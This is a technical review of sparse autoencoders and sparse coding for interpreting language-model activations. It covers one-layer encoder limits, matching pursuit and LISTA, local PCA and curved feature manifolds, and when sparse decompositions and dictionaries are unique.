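The theorem also extends to encoders with biases, and the argument works for TopK with k = 2. Comparing scores helps TopK choose the atoms, but TopK would still need the right coefficients for every pair of active features, and one linear map can't give them all.

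### When one layer is enough

The theorem concerns the worst case. It says that some codes must come out wrong, but not how many or by how much. If the three features always had a strength of exactly 1 and never occurred together, the encoder

z = ReLU(2.5Dᵀx − 1.5)

would be perfect. An atom's score on itself is 1, which gives a coefficient of 1. Its score on another atom is at most 0.6, which gives 0. The counterexample needed features of different strengths.

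Earlier theoretical work gave conditions under which a single layer usually chooses the right atoms. Makhzani and Frey proved that TopK does so if k times the coherence is at most half the ratio of the weakest active coefficient to the strongest. Even if all active coefficients are equal, this requires a coherence of at most 1/(2k). The Welch bound, a lower limit on coherence, is about 0.031 for 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions, the size of the GPT-2 autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to any dictionary of that size when k is above 15, and their autoencoders used k = 64.

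However, a dictionary that fails the condition may still work. The three atoms have a coherence of 0.6, which is too high even for k = 1, yet TopK finds the right atom whenever only one is active. Makhzani and Frey were therefore wrong to infer that an autoencoder must have learned an incoherent dictionary if its reconstruction error reaches zero.

Rangamani and colleagues, in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017), analyzed random codes instead of the worst case. They showed that a ReLU layer finds the set of active features with a probability that approaches one as the number of atoms grows, provided that the encoder weights are close enough to the true atoms, the true atoms overlap little, and no active feature is too weak compared with the others. Their threshold is twice the typical interference, which is the average strength times k times a bound on the overlaps. *A Study of the Mathematics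 of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the proof and restates another assumption, that the strengths of the active features are uncorrelated. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) concludes that recovery is best when codes are as sparse as possible.

O'Neill and colleagues explain that their theorem is consistent with the earlier ones. The earlier theorems assume a starting point near the right dictionary and concern most codes from a random distribution, while O'Neill and colleagues' theorem concerns all codes. It also requires exact coefficients, whereas Rangamani and colleagues' theorem is only about which atoms are active.

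### How large the gap is in practice

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true features and the best-matching entries of the code:

- When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than a one-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.
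- When they supplied the true dictionary and trained the encoders only to reconstruct the data, the hidden layer improved the score by nearly 10%. Optimizing each code separately did best.
- When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others on the codes. On the dictionary, both sparse coding and the network with a hidden layer beat the sparse autoencoder by about 10%.

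Part of sparse coding's advantage may instead come from its objective allowing negative coefficients, which ReLU can't produce. O'Neill and colleagues describe the feature strengths as draws from a standard normal distribution, so half of them would be negative. Even a code that got every positive strength right and set every negative one to zero would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true values. The comparison between the two ReLU encoders doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of a gap.

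They also trained three methods on activations from the ninth layer of GPT-2, with 16,896 atoms and 406 million tokens. They scored interpretability by having one instance of GPT-4o describe an atom from the tokens that activated it most, and another use the description to predict where the atom would be active.

| Encoder | Relative squared error | Active atoms | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
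| One layer | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error, fewer active atoms and a higher interpretability score, although 22% of its atoms were never active, compared with 11% for the one-layer encoder. The result for sparse coding is harder to judge because the method used about half as many atoms, which may explain its higher error, and because O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimized it for this scale. The atom count also excludes coefficients below 10⁻⁵, since none were exactly zero. The experiment therefore supports using a somewhat stronger encoder, but not yet a full search. It doesn't measure the gap for TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders, which O'Neill and colleagues left for later work.

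### Encoders with several steps

An encoder can take several steps without running an open-ended search. Gregor and LeCun proposed such an encoder in 2010. According to Denil, they stopped an iterative sparse coding algorithm after a fixed number of steps and trained its parameters to predict the true sparse codes. The version based on ISTA is called LISTA, for "learned ISTA".

The ISTA update shows what the extra steps add. It can be written as

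z ← S_{ηλ}(ηDᵀx + (I − ηDᵀD)z),

where I is the identity matrix. The first term contains the scores that a one-layer encoder would compute. The second corrects them for overlaps with atoms that are already active. In the earlier ISTA example with η = 0.5, the correction lowers the first atom's score from 0.6 to the threshold of 0.5, which is why the second update makes that atom inactive. LISTA learns the two matrices instead of computing them from D.

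Costa, Fel and colleagues used plain matching pursuit as the encoder in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained the dictionary by gradient descent through all of the encoder's steps. The encoder reuses the decoder's atoms, so the model has about half as many parameters as a standard autoencoder.

On images of handwritten digits, the matching-pursuit autoencoder reconstructed better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at every sparsity level tested. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch, not the number for each input.) With k = 10, adding atoms to the dictionary kept improving its reconstruction after the others had leveled off. It chose atoms resembling whole digits first and pen strokes later. Its dictionary had more overlap than most of the others, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less. One-layer encoders do best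 with dictionaries whose atoms all overlap little, which may prevent them from learning atoms for similar features.

A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), extends the comparison to four image networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP. Matching pursuit explained more variance at similar sparsity in all four. It also let the researchers change k after training. Additional steps never increase the error, whereas a TopK autoencoder can get worse if k differs from its training value.

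The same paper tests autoencoders on an artificial hierarchy of 20 features, in which three of the 11 general features each have three more specific ones. When specific features under the same general one overlapped little or moderately, only the matching-pursuit autoencoder recovered both the overlaps within each level and the separation between levels. When they overlapped strongly, it lost accuracy too.

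Greedy selection can also pick the wrong atoms. In the earlier example of d₁ + 2d₂ = (2.2, 1.6), matching pursuit picked d₂ and d₃. TopK with k = 2 and E = Dᵀ correctly picks d₁ and d₂, but gives them coefficients of 2.2 and 2.6 instead of 1 and 2.

### Other ways to train the dictionary

Valentin and colleagues tested whether a classical algorithm finds a better dictionary than a sparse autoencoder does. They compared DB-KSVD, their fast version of K-SVD, with sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. On Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU autoencoder on almost every measure except automated interpretability, and it was generally competitive with newer autoencoders, again except on interpretability. On DINOv2, it explained 81.7% of the variance, compared with 79.4% for a sparse autoencoder, but it was worse at identifying an image class from a single atom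 (0.893 against 0.932).

Valentin and colleagues conclude that autoencoders find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem, and that both autoencoders and DB-KSVD may be close to the best possible scores. The first conclusion is reasonable, because DB-KSVD has no one-layer encoder and should have done clearly better if that encoder were a serious obstacle. The second is more speculative, because DB-KSVD also relies on approximate greedy codes, and two approximate methods can reach similar scores without either being close to a limit.

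Sparse autoencoders can also keep the one-layer encoder and use only the alternating training from dictionary learning. In *SplInterp*, Budd and colleagues alternated between taking gradient steps on the encoder and solving exactly for the decoder by least squares. They proved that an idealized version, which also solves the encoder step exactly, converges to a critical point under certain assumptions, but the practical version has no such guarantee.

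Their method helped most when data were scarce. On handwritten digits, it had a much lower test error than ordinary gradient training when both used 1% to 25% of the training images. On Gemma-2-2B with ReLU, it was better at every amount of data, and its codes were about 15% sparser. With TopK, it became unstable on Gemma unless k was large, and even at k = 320 and k = 640 it did worse than ordinary training. Neither this method nor DB-KSVD is clearly better than ordinary autoencoder training overall. Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to make its dictionary identifiable.

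### Whether a weak encoder is an advantage

Bricken and colleagues saw the simple encoder as a safeguard, because they worried that a more powerful one might extract features the network itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a language model computes its activations over many layers, so there is little reason to expect a single encoder layer to be enough to read them. Their GPT-2 results are evidence that stronger encoders don't have to produce less interpretable atoms. But an atom can be interpretable without being something the network uses, so these results don't settle Bricken and colleagues' concern.

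A stronger encoder can also fit noise. Suppose the true activation is d₁ = (1, 0) and noise changes it to (1, 0.1). Orthogonal matching pursuit with k = 2 selects d₁, then adds d₂ to fit the noise. It reconstructs the noisy activation perfectly, but uses an atom that is not part of the true activation.

The problem here arises because the search must use two atoms, not because it is too powerful. With an ℓ1 penalty and λ = 0.25, a full search keeps only d₁, with a coefficient of 0.75. The first ISTA step with the same λ and a step size of 1 gives the code (0.75, 0.43, 0.27), so all three atoms are active. A weak encoder can therefore produce more false activations than a strong one. Training could suppress these activations by making the biases more negative, but the encoder would then miss features that are present but weak.

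Still, a code that scores better on the sparse coding objective isn't always more useful. Denil found that how close a code came to the optimum was "surprisingly uncorrelated" with how well it worked for classifying images. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with known features, matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstructed inputs well without learning the true features.

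## In what sense sparse codes approximate nonlinear PCA

A sparse autoencoder is a nonlinear version of PCA only in the limited sense that it can follow a curved shape with many flat pieces, much as short straight lines can follow a circle. Its decoder is linear, so any fixed set of active atoms can reconstruct only one flat piece of activation space. The nonlinearity comes from the encoder, which selects different sets of atoms for different activations.

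### Three things "nonlinear PCA" can mean

"Nonlinear PCA" often refers to a method that Mark Kramer published in 1991, which replaces PCA's flat surface with a curved one. It uses a five-layer neural network with only a few numbers in the middle layer and nonlinear layers on either side. As those numbers vary, the output moves along the curved surface. The decoder has to be nonlinear because, by Bourlard and Kamp's argument, a nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder can't improve on PCA when the code can take any value. A sparse autoencoder's decoder is linear, so it isn't nonlinear PCA in this sense.

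Local PCA keeps the surfaces flat but uses many of them. Kambhatla and Leen (1997), in *Dimension Reduction by Local Principal Component Analysis*, developed it as a fast alternative to neural networks. An earlier conference paper of theirs, *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*, gives the basic procedure:

1. Divide the data into regions with vector quantization.
2. In each region, subtract the centroid and run PCA on what remains.
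3. Encode a point as the number of its region plus its coefficients on that region's first few axes.

Assigning each point to the region with the nearest centroid doesn't always give the smallest reconstruction error. Suppose one region has its centroid at (0, 0) and a horizontal axis, and another has its centroid at (4, 3) and a vertical axis. The point (3.5, 0) is closer to (4, 3), but it lies on the horizontal line through (0, 0). Kambhatla and Leen therefore also tried assigning each point to the region whose flat surface is nearest, which directly reduces the reconstruction error.

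They reduced recordings of vowels from 32 numbers to 2 and measured squared error relative to the data's squared length. The error was 0.0060 for PCA, 0.0055 for the best five-layer network and 0.0031 for local PCA. Training took 26 hours for that network and 16 minutes for local PCA. On images of faces, reduced from 50 numbers to 5, a five-layer network did better than local PCA, with an error of 0.052 against 0.099. Local PCA's error fell to 0.0009 when they trained and measured it on all 160 faces, but with 50 regions, each region had only about three faces. A centroid and five axes can fit any six points exactly, so the low error mostly reflects memorization.

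The sense of nonlinear PCA closest to sparse coding is fitting a union of flat subspaces. With k active atoms, every reconstruction lies in the k-dimensional subspace they span. For example, three perpendicular atoms with k = 2 give three planes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that classical subspace clustering assigns each data point to one subspace with its own axes. A dictionary instead builds its subspaces from shared atoms, so any two of the three planes have an atom in common.

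These pieces are less flexible than those of local PCA because they share atoms. Each region in local PCA also has its own centroid, while every subspace of a sparse autoencoder passes through the same offset b. If coefficients can't be negative, each piece is only part of a subspace; for example, two perpendicular atoms cover a quarter of a plane.

### The pieces of a sparse autoencoder

*SplInterp* makes the idea of flat pieces exact. Let S be the set of active atoms, and let a subscript S mean that we keep only the rows or columns for those atoms. As long as S stays the same, the autoencoder computes

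x̂ = D_S(E_S x + c_S) + b.

This is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant. The autoencoder is therefore piecewise affine, with one piece for each set of atoms that can be active together. There are at most 2^m such sets for ReLU and JumpReLU, and at most m!/(k!(m − k)!) for TopK. Each set is active in a convex region with flat boundaries.

The reconstruction isn't always continuous from one piece to the next. With ReLU, an atom's coefficient shrinks to zero before the atom drops out, so the reconstruction changes continuously. With JumpReLU and TopK, an atom can drop out while its coefficient is still above zero, so the reconstruction can jump. For example, a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 might have the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and encoder weights equal to the atoms. It would reconstruct (1, 0.99) as (1, 0) and (0.99, 1) as (0, 1), although the two points are almost identical.

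For TopK, the regions form a power diagram, which generalizes the nearest-centroid regions of k-means. Each centroid μ has a weight w, and a point x belongs to the centroid with the smallest value of ‖x − μ‖² − w. To see the connection for k = 1, let e be an atom's encoder weights and c its bias, and set μ = e and w = ‖e‖² + 2c. Then

‖x − μ‖² − w = ‖x‖² − 2(e·x + c),

so the smallest weighted distance belongs to the atom with the highest score. The centroids here are encoder weights, which can differ from the decoder's atoms.

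For larger k, each set of k atoms has one centroid, at the average of their encoder weights. This limits the possible diagrams, for the same reason that the pairwise sums of four atoms can't be placed freely. The general limit holds, but Budd and colleagues wrongly give the corners of a regular hexagon as an arrangement that four vectors can't produce. Those corners are exactly the pairwise averages of (1, √3), (1, −√3), (0, 0) and (−2, 0).

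### Five approximations of a circle

The differences between these methods are easy to compute for points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The points have mean zero and an average squared length of 1, so the mean squared error equals the fraction of variance left unexplained.

| Method | Coefficients per point | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| PCA with one component | 1 | 0.5 |
| K-means with 8 centroids | none | 0.0504 |
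| 8 atoms, one active | 1 | 0.0498 |
| Local PCA with 8 pieces, one axis each | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 4 atoms, two active | 2 | 0 |

PCA captures one of two equally important directions, which leaves half the variance.

Each k-means centroid covers an arc of 45 degrees. The mean of such an arc lies at a distance of sin(π/8)/(π/8) ≈ 0.9745 from the origin, so the error is 1 − 0.9745² ≈ 0.0504. Of this, about 0.0498 comes from spread along the arc and 0.0005 from spread toward or away from the center.

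A single active atom with a free coefficient barely helps, because the coefficient can only move the reconstruction toward or away from the origin. This removes the radial error of 0.0005 but leaves the error of 0.0498 along the arc. Local PCA also uses one coefficient per point, but its axis points along the arc, so only the radial error remains. Its relative advantage over k-means grows with the number of pieces, since doubling that number divides the k-means error by about 4 and the local PCA error by about 16.

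The four atoms in the last row are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Coefficients can't be negative here, so each axis needs one atom in each direction. For the point (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 0.6, −0.6, 0.8 and −0.8. TopK with k = 2 keeps 0.6 and 0.8, which reconstructs the point exactly. Every other point on the circle can be reconstructed exactly in the same way.

These atoms span the plane that contains the curve rather than following the curve itself. They would reconstruct (3, 0.1) or any other point of the plane equally well, so the code preserves the circle without distinguishing it from the rest of the plane. The eight atoms do follow the curve, since each covers one stretch of it. A sparse code can therefore represent a curved feature either by tiling it with many specialized atoms or by spanning its plane with a few general ones.

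A curved surface in Kramer's sense would need only one number, the angle, to describe a point on a circle. But a continuous encoder can't give every point its own number, because some pair of opposite points must share one.

### Accuracy against shared atoms

Budd and colleagues also prove that the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder combines clustering with local PCA. If we fix the regions and allow a separate affine map of limited rank in each, finding the best map within a region is the ordinary PCA problem. The best map therefore subtracts the region's mean and projects onto its leading principal axes. If we add a penalty of λ per point for each axis, a region should keep the axes along which its variance exceeds λ, so regions where the data vary in more directions get more axes.

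They illustrated the result with 100 points from three clusters in the plane. TopK autoencoders consistently had lower error than k-means but higher error than local PCA with one axis per cluster.

Local PCA achieves this accuracy, but its codes are hard to compare across regions. On the circle, a coefficient of 0.2 means a small step up or down in the region around (1, 0), but left or right in the region around (0, 1). Budd and colleagues point out that entry j of the code in one region is unrelated to entry j in another. In a sparse autoencoder, a coefficient of 0.6 on the atom (1, 0) contributes the same vector wherever it occurs, so someone who wants to know what an atom represents can look at every input that activates it.

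The theorem compares methods with the same regions and ranks, not the same number of stored vectors. This matters when features combine. Suppose each activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, in a perpendicular plane. With eight arcs per circle, local PCA needs 64 regions, one for each pair of arcs. Each region has a centroid and two axes, so local PCA stores 192 vectors, and its error is 0.001. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct every activation exactly with eight atoms, four per plane, and four active at a time. Budd and colleagues leave finding the best autoencoder with shared atoms to future work.

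The 64 centroids don't describe the separate circles either. Each has a length of 0.97 in both planes, so none lies near either circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove more generally that, for two shapes in perpendicular subspaces, centroids close to the sums of the shapes can't be close to the first shape alone unless the second comes close to zero. Methods based on regions therefore tend to describe combinations of features, while sparse codes can in principle separate them.

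### Local PCA on language models

The mixtures of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B are a probabilistic relative of local PCA. For region j, the model is

x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + noise.

Here μⱼ is the region's centroid, Wⱼ is a matrix with ten columns, and z contains ten independent standard normal numbers. The noise is independent in each coordinate and has the same variances in every region. Unlike the local PCA above, the model gives each activation a probability of belonging to each region.

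As with a linear autoencoder, the data determine only the subspace around each centroid, not the individual columns of Wⱼ.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on 100 million activations each. They used two layers of each model and about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per mixture. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme. Moving activations toward the centroid of one region made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving them along one of that region's axes favored "detective", "espionage" and "spy".

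The mixture located information better than the sparse autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B, as it had in Gemma-2-2B. It scored 81.6% against 70.6% on a city's continent, 67.3% against 56.8% on its language, and 62.8% against 57.6% on its country. On the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question, it scored 70.5% against 65.6%. But ordinary PCA scored 74.3% on this last task, and it also beat the sparse autoencoder on it in Gemma-2-2B. So the autoencoder's low score on this task isn't evidence that the information requires local surfaces.

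In the steering tests, moving an activation toward a centroid replaced part of the activation, while adding an atom kept all of it. Shafran and colleagues chose addition because earlier work had found it most effective for autoencoders. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

They also measured how much of each decomposition a person could interpret. They split each activation into parts and divided the sum of the lengths of the interpretable parts by the sum for all parts. This ratio was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders, based on 50 activations per method.

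This gap is hard to interpret because the two methods were judged by different criteria. For the mixture, each activation had only two parts to judge, the centroid and the offset from it. Human annotators judged the offset as a whole, by whether the activation's neighbors within the region shared a concept that distant points lacked. For the autoencoder, a language model judged each active atom separately, by whether its published description fit the context. An atom that makes sense only together with others would fail this test. A fairer comparison would also judge groups of atoms.

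The mixtures reconstruct activations less accurately than sparse autoencoders in Bhalla and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B, where explained variance is about 0.55 for a mixture of factor analyzers and 0.84 to 0.96 for standard sparse autoencoders. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the autoencoders used far more coefficients. The TopK versions used 64 to 256 per activation, whereas Shafran and colleagues' mixtures use ten within each region.

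### Curved features in language models

The choice between tiling and spanning matters only if networks have curved features. The best-known examples are the circles of weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The weekdays cluster near the corners of a heptagon, but in Mistral 7B the space between the corners also has meaning. Activations for "very early" on a weekday lie closer to the previous day, and those for "very late" lie closer to the next one.

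*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B does not represent weekdays as a ring, using prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." One atom per weekday is a natural description if each weekday has its own spoke, but if the weekdays form a ring, those seven atoms divide up a single feature.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for other such shapes, which they call manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces with few dimensions), in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, years on a helix, and temperatures and ages along a line. They also moved activations step by step between neighboring centroids, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. This is evidence that the model uses the activation's position, but weaker evidence that the curve matters, since a straight path between distant centroids might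 also change the answers smoothly.

### Tiling a curve or spanning its plane

Reconstruction error alone doesn't determine which solution an autoencoder learns. Four atoms along the axes reconstruct the circle with zero error, and so do eight evenly spaced atoms if a search can combine the two nearest to each point. An ℓ1 penalty favors the larger dictionary because its coefficients add up to 1.05 on average, compared with 4/π ≈ 1.27 for four atoms. With 24 atoms, the average is 1.006. By the triangle inequality, the sum can't be below 1, so adding more atoms reduces it less and less.

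Trained autoencoders do exploit this. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as the dictionary grew to dozens of atoms, with each atom active on a shorter arc. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms.

When the points also varied in their distance from the center, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, which suggests one atom for each direction along each axis. The same happened with JumpReLU. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, because features usually vary in strength.

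The likely cause is the one-layer encoder. A full search would still benefit from more atoms, since a point twice as far from the center needs only coefficients twice as large. But a ReLU atom is active on one side of a straight line, so the range of angles it selects changes with distance. A line that cuts off an arc of 45 degrees at radius 1 cuts off 125 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5. TopK without biases can select the same range at every distance, because it chooses atoms by the activation's direction alone. The reassuring result may therefore not carry over to TopK, which Michaud and colleagues didn't test.

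Tiling would be a problem because it uses up atoms. In a model that Michaud and colleagues adapted from work on neural scaling, the autoencoder divides N atoms among features to minimize its total loss. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and n atoms reduce a feature's loss to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, adding atoms to common features can reduce the total loss more than finding rare ones, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation, a single common curved feature took up most of 100 million atoms, and the autoencoder found only 3 million features.

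Michaud and colleagues don't settle whether this happens in practice. In published autoencoders for Gemma, atom frequencies fall with slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 on logarithmic scales, which they take to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these values would give a negative α and rule out the harmful case. Neither reading is reliable, however, because atoms may not match features one to one. Michaud and colleagues also found few nearly identical atoms in these autoencoders, which is some evidence against very fine tiling.

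Bhalla and colleagues tested for tiling more directly. They say an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs all of it. In shattering, each atom covers its own part of the manifold. In dilution, many atoms with overlapping ranges are active together, so no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

In the first experiment, TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms reconstructed artificial data in 128 dimensions, built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points on four shapes. Capture was best at around k = 4, with shattering at lower values and dilution at higher ones. This optimum is surprisingly low, because four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average. Statistical groupings of the atoms matched the true shapes most clearly at k = 8 to 16, which is closer to the ten or so one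 would expect.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they built up a group of atoms one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the group could reconstruct. The explained variance leveled off only when the number of atoms was well above the number of dimensions the manifold spans. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime. Such an autoencoder can preserve the geometry of a feature even though no single atom reveals much about it.

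This conclusion is partly a matter of interpretation, as the atoms for years show. Some were active every ten years and so responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat them as fragments of one helix. But the model could also use the last digit and the decade as separate features, in which case separating them would be correct.

If atoms do share a manifold, the next step is to group them. Grouping them by similar direction works poorly, since atoms that span a plane can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which atoms are active together. It found groups for temperature, color and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in science. The overall geometry of a given manifold also varied much less between autoencoders than the individual atoms did. Bhalla and colleagues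 still describe grouping atoms after training as a workaround, because atoms with mixed roles make the groups unreliable.

### Matching the number of dimensions

Local PCA can give each region as many axes as its data need, whereas TopK allows k atoms for every input. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes VAEase, which similarly adapts the number of code entries it uses to each input. It builds on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each code entry and sends the decoder a random sample. Training turns unneeded entries into pure noise with a standard deviation near 1. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the decoder must then ignore such an entry for all inputs. VAEase multiplies each entry by one minus its standard deviation, which removes the noise only for the inputs that don't need the entry.

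Lu and colleagues tested it on data from several manifolds of known dimension and counted the entries each method used on every manifold:

| Method | Three flat subspaces | Four curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| Autoencoder with ℓ1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| TopK autoencoder | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

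The flat subspaces are more informative than the curved case. TopK had the correct k = 4, but different points in the same subspace used different sets of atoms, for a total of 7 to 10. An autoencoder can therefore fragment a feature even when the feature is flat. In the curved case, all methods had nonlinear decoders, unlike the sparse autoencoders used in interpretability.

Lu and colleagues also prove that, as the decoder's noise approaches zero, the best VAEase solution uses the right number of entries on each manifold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution. It assumes that each input lies on one manifold, as in classical subspace clustering, so it doesn't cover activations that are sums of several features.

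On 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase used 22.5 entries on average and had a reconstruction error of 39.5, while a TopK autoencoder with 30 active entries had an error of 45.1. Lu and colleagues compared only error and sparsity on these activations, so it is unknown whether the sparser code's entries are easier to interpret.

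## When a sparse decomposition is unique

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations may learn different atoms, or they may learn the same atoms but combine them differently to rebuild the same activation. A decomposition is therefore unique only if the data determine the dictionary and each activation has only one sparse code in that dictionary.

### Whether the dictionary determines the code

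The three atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0.6, −0.8) satisfy d₂ + d₃ = 1.2d₁. The activation (1.2, 0) therefore has two exact codes. One uses d₁ with a coefficient of 1.2, and the other uses d₂ and d₃ with a coefficient of 1 each, so the activation alone is not enough to determine which features produced it.

A preference for sparsity breaks the tie, but not always correctly. The code with d₁ has fewer active atoms (one instead of two) and a smaller sum of coefficients (1.2 instead of 2), so both kinds of penalty choose it, even if the network had activated the other two features. The ℓ1 penalty makes the same mistake for every mixture of d₂ and d₃. If their strengths are b and c, and b is at least as large as c, then

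bd₂ + cd₃ = 1.2c d₁ + (b − c)d₂.

The coefficients on the right add up to b + 0.2c, which is less than b + c. So with this dictionary, a full search with an ℓ1 penalty never returns a code in which d₂ and d₃ are both active, however often the features occur together.

The spark of a dictionary shows when such ties can occur. It is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight non-zero, equals zero. Any two of the three atoms are independent, but 1.2d₁ − d₂ − d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule that if the spark is greater than 2k, every code with at most k active atoms is unique. If two different codes of this kind rebuilt the same activation, their difference would rebuild zero with at most 2k non-zero entries.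 Some set of at most 2k atoms would then be dependent, which a spark greater than 2k rules out.

The converse also holds. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) shows that splitting a linear dependency among a few atoms into two groups gives two sparse codes for the same vector. For the three atoms, only codes with one active atom are guaranteed to be unique.

The spark can't exceed n + 1, because any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent. Atoms drawn at random reach this maximum with probability one, so in 768 dimensions every code with up to 384 of them active is unique. Computing the spark of a learned dictionary, however, is NP-hard.

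Coherence is much easier to compute, because it requires only a comparison of each pair of atoms. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that codes are unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where μ is the coherence. For the three atoms, μ is 0.6 and the bound is 1.33, so again only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique. Wang and colleagues state a weaker condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, but this can't be sufficient. The three atoms satisfy it at k = 2, and (2.2, 1.6) is both d₁ + 2d₂ and a sum of d₂ and d₃.

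The coherence bound is conservative. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound means μ is at least 0.033, so Donoho and Elad's condition can't guarantee uniqueness for any k above 15. For random atoms, the spark condition guarantees uniqueness up to k = 384.

Exact uniqueness is also not enough in practice, because two very different codes might rebuild almost the same activation. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring sparse codes to keep roughly their length when decoded. For codes with at most s non-zero entries, Candes and Tao define δ_s as the smallest number for which

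(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖².

If δ at 2k entries is below 1, codes with k active atoms are unique, by the same argument about differences. If two such codes both rebuild an activation to within a distance ε, they differ from each other by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For the three atoms, δ₂ is 0.6, so two one-atom codes can differ by at most 3.2ε. But δ₃ is 1, because all three atoms can cancel, so there is no limit when the difference between two codes uses all three.

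Even a unique code may be hard to find. Candes and Tao proved that minimizing the ℓ1 norm finds it under a condition they call roughly "three times as strict". For random dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, their theorem covers only codes that use up to 0.023% of the atoms, which is less than one atom in a dictionary of 1,536. In their experiments, the method worked until about 17% of the atoms were active, or about 260 of 1,536. A dictionary that fails one of these conditions may therefore still have codes that can be recovered exactly.

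Wang and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues as showing that a TopK autoencoder with zero error must have a dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k. This would make uniqueness easy to check, but zero error on the training data doesn't guarantee such a spark. The atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) rebuild every point on a circle exactly at k = 2, but opposite atoms are dependent, so the spark is only 2. The conclusion would follow if the encoder returned the right code for every combination of k atoms, but O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder can't do this with an overcomplete dictionary when k is 2 or more.

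### Whether the data determine the dictionary

All of these guarantees assume that the dictionary is known. Klindt and colleagues use them to argue that sparse coding can find the underlying features, up to their order, in networks trained to classify. They argue that these networks represent the features linearly, so results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse codes, apply. But in a trained network the dictionary is unknown too, so the argument also needs a reason why the data should determine it.

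The order, sign and scale of the atoms are always arbitrary. Mixing the atoms also leaves PCA's objective unchanged, but it usually makes the codes less sparse.

For the points (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), counting non-zero coefficients singles out both features, as the ℓ1 criterion did. The horizontal coordinates form the row (2, 4, 0, 0) and the vertical ones form the row (0, 0, 1, 3). In any exact reconstruction with two atoms, each atom's coefficients across the four points are a weighted sum of these rows. A sum that uses both rows has four non-zero entries, while each row alone has two. The sparsest possible coefficients are therefore the strengths of the two features.

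In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that activations with random sparse codes can determine the dictionary. They assumed no noise, exactly n linearly independent atoms, and coefficients that are non-zero independently of each other with the same small probability. Determining the dictionary then takes on the order of n log n activations. When codes are very sparse, this is about as few as possible, since every atom has to appear at least once.

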